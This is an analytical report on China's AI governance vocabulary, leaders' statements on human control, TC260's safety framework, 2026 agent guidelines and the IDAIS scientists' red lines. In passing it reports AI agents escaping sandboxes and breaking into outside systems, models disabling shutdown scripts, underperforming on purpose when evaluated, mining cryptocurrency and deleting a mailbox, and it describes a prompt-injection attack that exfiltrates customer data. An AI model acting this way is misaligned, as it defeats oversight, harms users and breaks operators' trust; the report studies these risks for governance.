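# China's Position on AI Red Lines and Global AI Governance, and the Prospects for US-China Dialogue

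## What China means by red lines, human control and AI safety

China and the United States are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese government says that AI must always remain under human control and that its development has limits nobody may cross. It also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules, and developing countries to share in the benefits. President Xi Jinping set out the core of this position in October 2023 in a short document, the Global AI Governance Initiative, and officials have repeated and extended it since. The position now has more practical weight. In September 2026, Xi and US President Donald Trump agreed to create a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a report in the Brazilian news magazine Veja.

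China states most of its position first in Chinese. Several of the main terms have no single English equivalent, and official translators do not always translate them the same way, so someone who reads only the English can miss promises in the Chinese text or see ones it doesn't contain.

### Red lines and bottom lines

A red line (*hongxian*) is a limit that nobody may cross. In Chinese domestic policy, the term often refers to an actual line on a map. Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *三区三线* (2023), an entry in a city government glossary, explains that planners draw one red line around protected farmland and another around ecologically protected land, so anyone with the map can check whether a building site is on protected land.

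In diplomacy, "red line" is a much looser term. When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, he listed seven principles. One concerned the red lines that Beijing would let nobody challenge, according to *China is serious with respect to its red lines* (Tu, 2024). A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) criticizes the phrase's "utter lack of definition" and argues that much of its effect depends on speakers concealing what they mean. Vagueness may even help in a warning to a rival, but it does not help an engineer, who has to know what to test for.

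A bottom line (*dixian*) is the minimum condition that policy must preserve. Xi regularly uses the phrase "bottom-line thinking", which *The Bottom-Line Thinking of XI Jinping's National Governance* (Liu and Zhang, 2015) describes as actively defensive and alert to danger. He has told the party's National Security Commission to combine it with "extreme-case thinking" and to prepare for dangerous storms (quoted and explained in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, 2023). Bottom-line thinking is therefore a way of planning for bad outcomes by identifying what must hold even if much else goes wrong.

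In practice, the two terms overlap. Chinese environmental policy documents call for officials to have both "bottom-line thinking" and "red-line awareness" (Zhejiang Online, 2016). China Media Project's *Seven Bottom Lines* traces the history of the 2013 "Seven Bottom Lines", which limited what people could write online, so they were effectively red lines. Translators also interchange the terms. When Foreign Minister Wang Yi warned Washington over Taiwan in May 2020, a Chinese-language report used *dixian* ("bottom line") and *Time* magazine used "red line". The entry *red line 底線* in a University of Hong Kong glossary for interpreters lists the two terms together.

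Chinese diplomats usually speak of a "bottom line" on AI. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that countries must keep to "the bottom line of peaceful utilization and security and controllability", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English text, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). A year later, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of "the bottom line of security", as ETV Bharat reported in *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Both phrases describe something China wants to protect, but they don't specify what developers must not do or who would check. Attempts to define actual red lines for AI have come more from scientists, including a group of senior Chinese and Western researchers who met in Beijing in March 2024.

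### Anquan: safety, security or both

The Chinese word for "safety" in "AI safety", *anquan*, also means "security". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, warns about this ambiguity at the start of *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). *Anquan* can mean protection from accidents, such as a system escaping its operators, or from attacks, such as a break-in at a company that runs a model. It can also mean political stability, which in China includes keeping chatbots from criticising the Communist Party. German *Sicherheit* and Portuguese *segurança* are just as broad, but English translators have to choose between "safety" and "security".

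Translating *anquan* as "security" or "safety" can change what a sentence appears to be about. In the bilingual text of Xi's July 2026 keynote in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), he calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response in order to *zhulao anquan dixian*. The official English is "strengthen the line of security", but a translator could as fairly have written "firmly establish the safety bottom line". The official wording suggests protection against hackers, border control and policing, while the alternative suggests engineering to keep a machine from failing. The same sentence also calls for human control and the prevention of misuse, which fits either reading, and in the next sentence *anquan* plainly means national security. The official English also omits the term "bottom line", and "red line" appears in neither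 the Chinese nor the English text.

A later sentence in the speech changes more in translation. In the Chinese text, China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. The English version, "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", keeps the emphasis on caution but leaves out the equal weight given to development.

The same difficulty affects the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" (*anquan, kekao, kekong*), which Chinese leaders have applied to AI for years. Guo used that English wording in September 2026, while Xi's translators rendered the same Chinese words as "safe, secure and controllable". Sheehan judges that the older uses were about national security and sovereign control over AI, and had little to do with the technical safety of the systems. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a contributor to *Forum*, a collection of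 expert comments from Stanford University's DigiChina project, finds that "controllable" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A Chinese-made chip that no foreign government can cut off is controllable in the last sense, but this does not determine whether anyone can stop an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention) once it is running.

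China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is sceptical of Chinese promises of AI *anquan*, a word that can mean "safety" or "security". It argues that the 17 companies that signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024 had political security in mind first, although Western researchers had taken the pledge as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risks. Its main evidence is a set of standards that regulators released in March 2025, to which ten of the 17 companies contributed. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a Georgetown University translation of a draft national standard, supports the general point. Its introduction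 describes the standard as mainly about content that the party finds objectionable, and *anquan* occurs twice in the standard's title, translated once as "security" and once as "safety".

Sheehan points to a case in which AI *anquan* does not mean censorship. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause is in a subsection on public safety, together with food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief. The plenum dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section.

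Both findings can be true because the documents serve different purposes. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judged that control over sensitive content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules up to then. They found the fuller treatment of weapons misuse and loss of control in a non-binding safety framework. The type of document therefore matters at least as much as its wording.

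### How much "human control" covers

In its basic sense, human control means that people can direct, override and stop an AI system. Loss of control (*shikong*) means that a system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct it. Chinese texts differ in how much human control they call for. The safety framework calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and recommends "circuit breakers" for extreme situations, measures that engineers could at least try to build. Arcesati points to an essay in the party's leading theory journal, published the day before Xi's keynote, that seems to favour a broader goal of preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. In that broader sense, a society could gradually lose control even if people could still switch off every AI system.

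Sheehan and Singer describe the party as fearing that AI will escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". An American company and a Chinese ministry could therefore both sign a statement about human control but have different people in mind.

### Who speaks for China

Xi is general secretary of the Communist Party as well as president, and nobody outranks him. His public speech of July 2026 was unusual because he had previously made his fullest remarks on AI in closed study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, and outsiders saw only summaries. Other officials also take their wording from him. RAND's *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* describes the party's fixed formulas, or *tifa*, as phrases that carry a political judgement, that officials repeat verbatim, and that analysts can trace to a leader or a party institution.

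The phrase about AI always being under human control shows that a statement's authority depends on who issues it. An expert committee of the science ministry included the phrase in a set of ethical norms in 2021, when, Sheehan writes, it was soft law from a single ministry. Two years later, nearly the same wording appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which made it a principle of the top leadership.

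Premier Li Qiang heads the government and is, as Chan (2026), in *Premier says China's tech advancements an 'opportunity' for the world*, puts it, the country's "No. 2 leader". In June 2026 he warned that the world risked "losing control" of technologies such as AI if governments regulated too slowly, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*. (That sounds more like regulators losing their grip on an industry than like a machine escaping its operators, though the two are compatible.)

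The foreign ministry comments most often but usually adds the least new information. Guo's September 2026 answer repeated Xi's July speech almost line by line, including the phrases "inherent and secondary risks" and "just and equitable system". Xi's English text has "forestall loss of control" where Guo's has "prevent it from getting out of control", but this probably reflects different translators rather than a change of policy.

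The defence ministry presents the armed forces' position to the outside world, but the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi, commands them. A defence ministry statement is therefore good evidence of the public line on military AI but weak evidence of how the forces plan to use it. Diplomats also speak on the subject. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Sun Lei, China's deputy representative to the UN, urged caution with military AI in September 2026.

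For companies inside China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) matters more than any diplomat. Sheehan and Singer call it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It issues binding rules, and developers must file a model with it before they can legally launch it. Two bodies under the CAC published the safety framework, which is guidance, but Chinese guidance can quickly become more formal. A draft plan for the technical standards followed the framework's first version within four months. National law ranks above the CAC's rules, and a revision of the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 added an article on AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the article provides for better risk monitoring and "safety/security oversight", a translation that leaves both meanings open.

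Chinese scientists cannot commit the state to anything, but they have more influence on it than American scientists have on Washington. Sheehan explains that academics fill China's advisory bodies, while company executives keep a lower profile. Gao Wen, who runs a large AI laboratory and has written about catastrophic risks from AI, has led a Politburo study session on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) singles out three other figures with access to the leadership: Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. When such people sign a warning, the leadership is probably hearing the same concerns, though it may not act on them.

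### Statements, readouts and treaties

Xi's Initiative is a unilateral statement, one that a government makes only for itself. It binds no other state, and China can drop it at any time. In a joint statement, two or more governments approve a single text, so each has accepted every word in it.

A political commitment has no legal force, though a government that breaks one may lose credibility. In 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, China and 28 other parties, including the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Sheehan notes that the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, and that China had reason to sign even without sharing the fears behind it, since signing kept it in the international discussions. A treaty binds states under international law, usually after each has ratified it. States normally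 use a treaty to found an intergovernmental body, and Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) reported that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Founding an organisation does not by itself commit a state to limit what its companies may build.

After a closed meeting, governments often publish no joint text, only their own summaries, called readouts. Analysts compare these, treating a point that appears in both as probable common ground and a point that appears in only one as that side's account. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that at Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 Xi told Trump their countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. Veja reported this alongside Trump's speech at the same summit, in which he opposed any "globalist" regulation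 of AI. The Xinhua report is good evidence of what Xi asked for, but not that Trump agreed. Sometimes only one side publishes a readout. When AI Safety in China covered a 2025 British-Chinese dialogue on AI, the British government had published nothing and the Chinese readout gave little detail. A topic's absence from the readouts proves little, since governments leave out things that they did discuss.

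Analysts also compare a government's texts over time. AI Safety in China compared the summary of a 2025 Politburo study session with the 2024 plenum's general call for oversight, and found that the summary added monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi's 2026 keynote includes the same three measures. This repetition suggests that the policy is settled, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built the systems.

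All this concerns Track 1 talks, which are between governments. Track 2 talks are between people who hold no office, such as scientists and scholars. Scott Singer, Sheehan's co-author, convenes such meetings between American and Chinese AI experts. Participants in Track 2 can speak more freely and get into technical detail because nothing they agree to binds a state. The Beijing meeting of March 2024 was Track 2, and its red lines are recommendations from individuals, some of whom the Chinese leadership listens to.

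The United States and China matter more than other countries to limits on AI because they build most of the frontier models, and a limit that only one of them kept would not cover the other's. Poe Zhao of Hello China Tech, quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, says the United States has "a clear lead" in advanced chips and frontier computing and that China is its closest competitor. Models from both countries have also got past barriers meant to contain them. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a British government testing sandbox in August.

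## What Chinese leaders have said about keeping AI under human control

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, during the ninth World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi opened the conference on 17 July with his fullest public speech on AI. DW reported that it was his first time attending.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi raised human control in the second of his four points. The others covered openness and growth, respect between cultures, and global governance. He said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" (*neisheng he yansheng fengxian*). He said governments should put in place laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, partly to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (*shizhong chuyu renlei kongzhi zhi xia*).

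Xi did not explain the four items. He did not specify what a monitoring system would measure, what level would trigger a warning, or who would have the authority to shut things down in an emergency. The official English version also sounds closer to action than the Chinese. In English, governments should "put in place" the systems, while the Chinese verb is *tuidong goujian*, roughly "promote the building of".

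Near the end, Xi mentions loss of control (*shikong*) in a sentence that the official English translation changes. A more literal translation would be that the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must direct it toward good ends, the more precisely they must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. The official English drops this link between speed and control. It mentions AI's "staggering speed" and then asks governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The foreign ministry's English two months later was closer to Xi's Chinese. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) quotes Guo as saying that AI's speed makes it "all the more important" to calibrate regulation and "promptly strengthen safeguards".

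In Chinese, Xi ties the pace of the safeguards to the pace of the technology, without asking anyone to slow the technology down. A ministry could quote his middle clause in support of either stricter or lighter rules, because it tells officials to get the "measure" (*chidu*) of regulation right, and that measure can be too large as well as too small.

Xi compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that covers a thousand li in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. *联播+丨面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), a commentary from the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that speed stands for development and steadiness for *anquan*, and that China can give up neither. In the commentary, the market and good incentives make the horse fast, and "rules and bottom lines" are its reins.

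Xi ended his second point by objecting to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to putting one country's security above that of others. He named nobody, but China usually complains about American technology restrictions in these terms.

In the speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, said China would bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries, and valued the core of China's "smart economy" at over one trillion yuan. But he did not specify a test or a deadline for human control, or a level of capability at which a developer must stop. He has repeated his call for human control to Trump in equally general terms, at the White House on 24 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026), and in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans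 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

### How the wording developed

Chinese officials date their concern with AI risk to 2017. In December 2024, ambassador Fu Cong told the Security Council that the government's 2017 AI development plan had already set out to minimise risks. *Framing AI at the UN*, a policy brief from the University of Lodz in Poland, quotes his speech (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026). Xi's own early remarks were short. In a letter to the first World AI Conference in 2018, he wrote that countries should work together on the new questions AI raised in law, *anquan* (safety or security), employment, ethics and government. The sentence, quoted by CCTV, lists *anquan* among ordinary policy problems and does not mention machines acting on their own.

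In July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, China's ambassador at the time, Zhang Jun, said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to SCMP's *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*. Three years later, Xi also compared AI to a horse, but described it as an asset as long as someone held the reins. Zhang also wanted people to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", as China Daily (2023) reported. This is one of the more concrete things a Chinese official has said on the subject, because an engineer can test whether a stop button works. But Zhang did not define a critical moment, and an ambassador ranks well below the leadership.

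Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative followed three months later. Its Chinese text, which Shanghai's Development and Reform Commission has posted, warns of risks that are "hard to foresee" (*nanyi yuzhi*). It asks governments to keep improving the "controllability" (*kekongxing*) of AI technology, along with its safety, reliability and fairness, but doesn't specify how controllable a system has to be.

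The top leadership's clearest use of "red line" for AI came from Li Qiang, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January 2024. He said that humans must control machines and that machines must not control humans, according to Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024). He also said that AI development needed a red line that nobody should cross, but not where that line was. Other officials have since asked for such lines without saying what they should be. China Daily (2025) reported that senior cyberspace and justice officials at an internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 wanted the law to set precise "red lines and high lines" for AI. "High lines" are presumably standards to aim for. These officials were still asking for precise legal lines almost two years after Davos, which suggests that Li had no particular list in mind.

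According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in March 2024 that "brakes should be checked before setting off". Taken literally, this is stricter than Xi's 2026 call to improve the safeguards while the horse is already running, because a driver who finds faulty brakes does not leave. But Wang probably did not intend a rule about when companies may release models, since he gave equal weight to development and security in the same answer.

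In November 2024 Xi agreed with Biden that AI should not have control of nuclear weapons. This was the most definite limit in these years because it is a yes-or-no condition, unlike "controllable", although outsiders would struggle to check it. The agreement appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a list of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that campaigns for international limits on AI.

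In 2025 the leaders talked more about competition between countries than about machines. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said in Davos that January that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to discuss "robust rules" under the UN. Three of the four items on Xi's Shanghai list had already come up at the Politburo's study session that year. In July, Li called at the World AI Conference for "a global AI governance framework that has broad consensus", as MIRI quotes him. Xi's 2023 Initiative already contained almost the same words in Chinese (*juyou guangfan gongshi*, "with broad consensus"), and he used them again in 2026.

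Loss of control became prominent only in 2026. Xi raised it at a Politburo study session in January, in a discussion of future technologies in general, Arcesati writes in the DigiChina forum. In Dalian on 24 June, Li spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses". AFP, in a report carried by ARY News, summarized this as the world risking "losing control" if governments are too slow to regulate. In the sentences AFP quotes, however, Li described loss of control as a risk that was already growing, and said separately that there "could be serious consequences" if governance fell behind. His wording leaves more room for the machines themselves to be the problem. Xi's speech followed three weeks later, and Arcesati calls it his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI.

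MIRI presents this history as a consistent signal that China is willing to cooperate. Its quotations from Xi's speech match the official English, but it chose them to suit its argument. One uses an ellipsis to join the start of one sentence to the end of the next, which cuts his request for precise regulation. Another stops just before his complaint about national security. MIRI also writes that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", which overstates his request for measures to prevent this.

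The other quotations vary in reliability. Press reports from 2023 confirm Zhang's remarks about a horse and a stop button. MIRI relies on a C-SPAN video for Ding and a Reuters report for Li, so the exact English wording of their quotations is less authoritative than the official translation of Xi. Every mention of extinction or existential risk in the memo comes from scientists and scholars, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not political leaders. A reader skimming the list could easily attribute Yi Zeng's views to Xi. MIRI also leaves out Li's Davos remarks about machines and red lines, which would have helped its case.

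### Concern, diplomacy or political control

Xi may have started talking about loss of control because he is worried about it. He may also want China to look responsible next to the United States, or want a reason for the party to tighten its hold on the AI industry. He could have all of these motives at once.

The best evidence of real worry is the change in wording. "Controllable" had long been a flexible word in Chinese policy, but *shikong* ("loss of control") is harder to interpret as a preference for domestic chips. Arcesati sees further evidence in the phrase "inherent" risks, which may refer to flaws in the design of the models themselves. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, also writing in the DigiChina forum, notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI or mention it only briefly, whereas Xi put these risks near the front. A few days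 earlier, he had also given AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference.

Lu attributes the timing to Chinese models getting close to the frontier. While they lagged behind, Lu says, decision-makers in Beijing saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought that rules on applications were enough. An unnamed US official told the Los Angeles Times in September that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. That is an outsider's impression, though the US government would gain little by flattering Xi.

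The extent of this worry is less clear. Arcesati does not think the speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Xi also used the speech to encourage open source. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once a company has released a model this way, it cannot switch off the copies. A leader who expected current models to escape human control would be unlikely to encourage this, so Xi probably thinks the danger lies with later systems, or accepts some risk for the sake of influence abroad.

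Influence is certainly part of the motive. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, argues in the same forum that free Chinese models give Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. She sees the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a bid to compete with Washington over governance. A conference participant named Chen told Fortune (2026) that the speech could signal to developing countries that China is a reliable partner, and that China would not let America have a monopoly on AI. Lu, who takes the change in tone seriously, also thinks Chinese leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign audiences' fears, especially in countries where Chinese companies want customers.

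The study from Lodz is the largest body of evidence on how China presents AI to other governments. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło collected the Chinese texts of 794 speeches from the website of China's UN mission, all given by Chinese diplomats at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They labelled passages with seven themes and counted how often two themes occurred in the same passage. AI accounted for 322 of 8,451 labels, or 3.8%. When AI shared a passage with another theme, the other theme was development 40% of the time, governance 29% and security 13%. Criticism of the West or of "hegemony" made up under 2%, which is surprisingly low given how often Chinese diplomats object to "small circles" of rich countries.

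Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that the main feature of China's diplomatic language is "the deliberate use of normative ambiguity". Diplomats repeat phrases such as "fairness" and "people-centred development" without defining them, so very different governments can agree to them and China does not commit to a legal standard. The diplomats also leave out surveillance, data governance and any means of enforcement.

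The passages the two authors quote are clearly vague. They infer that the vagueness is deliberate, but counting themes cannot establish that. The quoted passages on AI all date from 2024. The brief's count of passages on the hegemony theme, before adding references to the United States, is given as 196, 232 and 415 in different places, though its figures for AI are consistent.

These counts support the diplomatic reading only in part. They show China courting developing countries with training, infrastructure and access to technology, while security came up much less often. If talk of losing control were mainly a performance for those countries, one would expect more of it at the UN. However, the study has no separate theme for loss of control, and it ends before the leaders' wording changed in 2026. The message also had an audience at home. Xi raised the subject at the Politburo session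 in January, and China Military Online, the armed forces' news site, used the line on human control as the headline for its video of the Shanghai speech.

For the party, human control of AI includes control by the party. Writing for DigiChina, Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, describes an example from the conference. Participants in side meetings on governing AI agents discussed whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers, like those of Chinese citizens but with more digits, from manufacture until they are taken out of service, so that they could be monitored in real time. Such a register would help trace dangerous machines, and it would also extend a familiar system of state supervision to robots.

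Still, political control alone does not explain the speech very well. Xi discussed culture and the values that should shape AI under his third point, separately from loss of control (*shikong*) and emergency response. If he had mainly wanted to justify censorship, he could have used the existing vocabulary for it instead of *shikong*.

Later policy should make his priorities clearer. Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry. More research would be good evidence of worry about the systems themselves, but tighter regulation would be harder to interpret. Schaefer expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. The party would want both whether it was worried about dangerous AI or about its own authority.

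## The written limits in China's safety framework and in scientists' joint statements

Xi and Li left others to work out what human control means in practice. The most detailed official answer is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee has revised every September since 2024. Chinese and Western scientists have also drafted red lines together, outside government, and two research groups in Shanghai have tested models against some of them.

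### Three versions of the safety framework

The committee, known as TC260, sets cybersecurity standards and wrote the framework under the guidance of the CAC. The official release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the series as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 worked with 26 research institutes, universities and companies on the third version, according to the OhmyNews commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026).

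None of the four principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from September 2024, is about loss of control. The framework describes it as a possibility for the distant future. The Straits Times reports that TC260 could not rule out that AI would someday obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

A year later, Version 2.0 added a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence as a trigger, after which the system gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. It also added a fifth principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

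Parts of this scenario are hard to test for. There is no agreed test for self-awareness, and people might recognise a sudden leap in intelligence only after it had happened. Self-copying and resource gathering are easier to test for because a tester can observe both.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also includes a box citing industry reports of things models have already done. In these reports, some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so they could keep working. Others detected that they were being evaluated, then performed worse on purpose or hid their actions to get a more favourable result. Others broke out of isolated test environments to raise their scores and entered real outside systems. TC260 names no model or company, but the last case closely resembles the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's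 agents.

Refusal to shut down is much easier to check than self-awareness, because a tester can give the command and see whether the process ends. Deception is harder to check, because a model that deceives well produces the same test results as one that doesn't deceive. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. In the preface, it also sees signs that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and asks for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what humans can predict and control.

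The framework also helps explain Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks", because TC260 uses both terms as categories. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment, and include models deceiving their testers or making up facts. Secondary risks are effects on society, the environment and ethics, including a possible escape of AI from human control. TC260's definition of inherent risks supports Arcesati's view that "inherent" may refer to flaws in the models themselves. But the category also includes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software, which OhmyNews singles out as the most notable clause. An American official who agreed to discuss "inherent risks" could therefore find chip controls on the agenda.

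In version 3.0, the principle on loss of control begins with agents whose behaviour gets out of control, then repeats the sentence on human control from Xi's Shanghai speech almost word for word. In the introduction to the principles, the committee calls innovation and development the "first priority". A few lines later it asks for research into shared norms for catastrophic AI risks, which suggests it does not think it already has them.

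### Grades, measures and legal force

Version 2.0 introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. In version 3.0, the grade depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. OhmyNews reports a scale of five levels. The same model could therefore get a low grade when it recommends films and a high one when it helps run a power station. The grade is a sensible way to decide how much protection a product needs, but it makes a poor red line because it describes a use of the model, and a developer can't use it to decide whether to stop training a more capable one.

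The recommended measures are more specific, especially for agents. Version 2.0 already included the "circuit breakers" and the human final decision at critical stages. Version 3.0 adds a separate appendix on managing agents, which OhmyNews compares to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person has to approve high-risk operations. Operators must withdraw a retired agent's credentials and stop any processes still running, because a forgotten process with working credentials would run unsupervised. An auditor could check most of these measures from access records.

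Checking whether companies follow the framework is still a weak point. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on the website of China National Radio, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC data and technology centre, said more frankly in the same report that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and of how well safety guardrails work. If regulators do not yet test guardrails regularly, they cannot know how many companies follow the framework's advice on them.

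A company that ignores the framework does not in itself break the law. In an interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared the framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. The English version, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), uses "benchmark" instead of "ruler". Wen also expects companies that follow the framework to win more trust from users.

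Even so, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence over AI policy partly through TC260's yearly updates. According to OhmyNews, the framework feeds into national standards, then industry rules, then company practice. China has already issued one standard on the identity of agents. The foreign ministry also uses the framework. ETV Bharat reported that Guo cited version 3.0 the day after its release, when reporters asked him about warnings from American AI researchers.

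### The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the state economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and ask developers to protect agents against system vulnerabilities, manipulated algorithms and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the information a model learns from or uses.

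A company could test itself on all four abilities. The Mondaq legal article *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (2026) describes an attack that would make a good exercise. Someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or PDF, and a company's agent reads it, fetches customer data and sends the data to an outside address. The company could stage this with fake data, then measure how long its monitoring takes to notice, whether anyone stops the agent before the email goes out, and how well the system recovers. But the duty, as the press reports it, is to "improve" these abilities, with no minimum level, so a company could meet it by catching three attacks in ten this year and four next year.

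The Mondaq lawyers class the guidelines as a policy document, though some news reports call them "rules". The lawyers expect liability to come mostly from existing law. For example, if an agent leaked customer data, the company could face claims under data protection and cybersecurity rules or for breach of contract.

The guidelines say users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say over them. This covers everything an agent decides, but its practical effect depends heavily on whether the user gets to decide before or after the agent acts. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) describes incidents in which agents changed system permissions in the middle of the night, used servers to mine cryptocurrency without the engineers' knowledge, and emptied a safety chief's personal mailbox. The mailbox's owner may have had final authority, but it was of little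 use once the messages were gone. Version 3.0's requirement for human approval of high-risk operations comes closer to solving this problem, provided someone decides in advance which operations are high-risk. Deleting an entire mailbox would probably count, though deleting one email would not.

### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of Track 2 meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a statement with five red lines. They asked for research to turn the lines into practical tests before any system came close to crossing them. The statement has no such tests, so the last column of the table gives examples of what evaluators could look for.

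| Red line | Limit in the Beijing statement | How a tester could recognise a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. | The system starts a working copy of itself, or builds a successor at least as capable, and nobody approved or helped. |
| Power seeking | No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly. | Logs show that it acquired permissions, money or computing power that its task did not need. |
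| Weapons assistance | No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. | People using the system do much better on harmless substitute tasks than people who have only ordinary tools. |
| Cyberattacks | No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. | It completes an attack on a realistic copy of a company's network without human help. |
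| Deception | No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines. | It behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it, or hides abilities that testers later bring out by other means. |

These lines are far more specific than anything Xi or Li has said, but they still rely on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently", which two honest testers could apply differently. They also mix a limit on what a system does (power seeking) with limits on what it is able to do (replication, cyberattacks and deception). A model able to rob a bank through its network would cross the cyberattack line even if it never tried, whereas a model able to amass power would cross the power-seeking line only if it tried.

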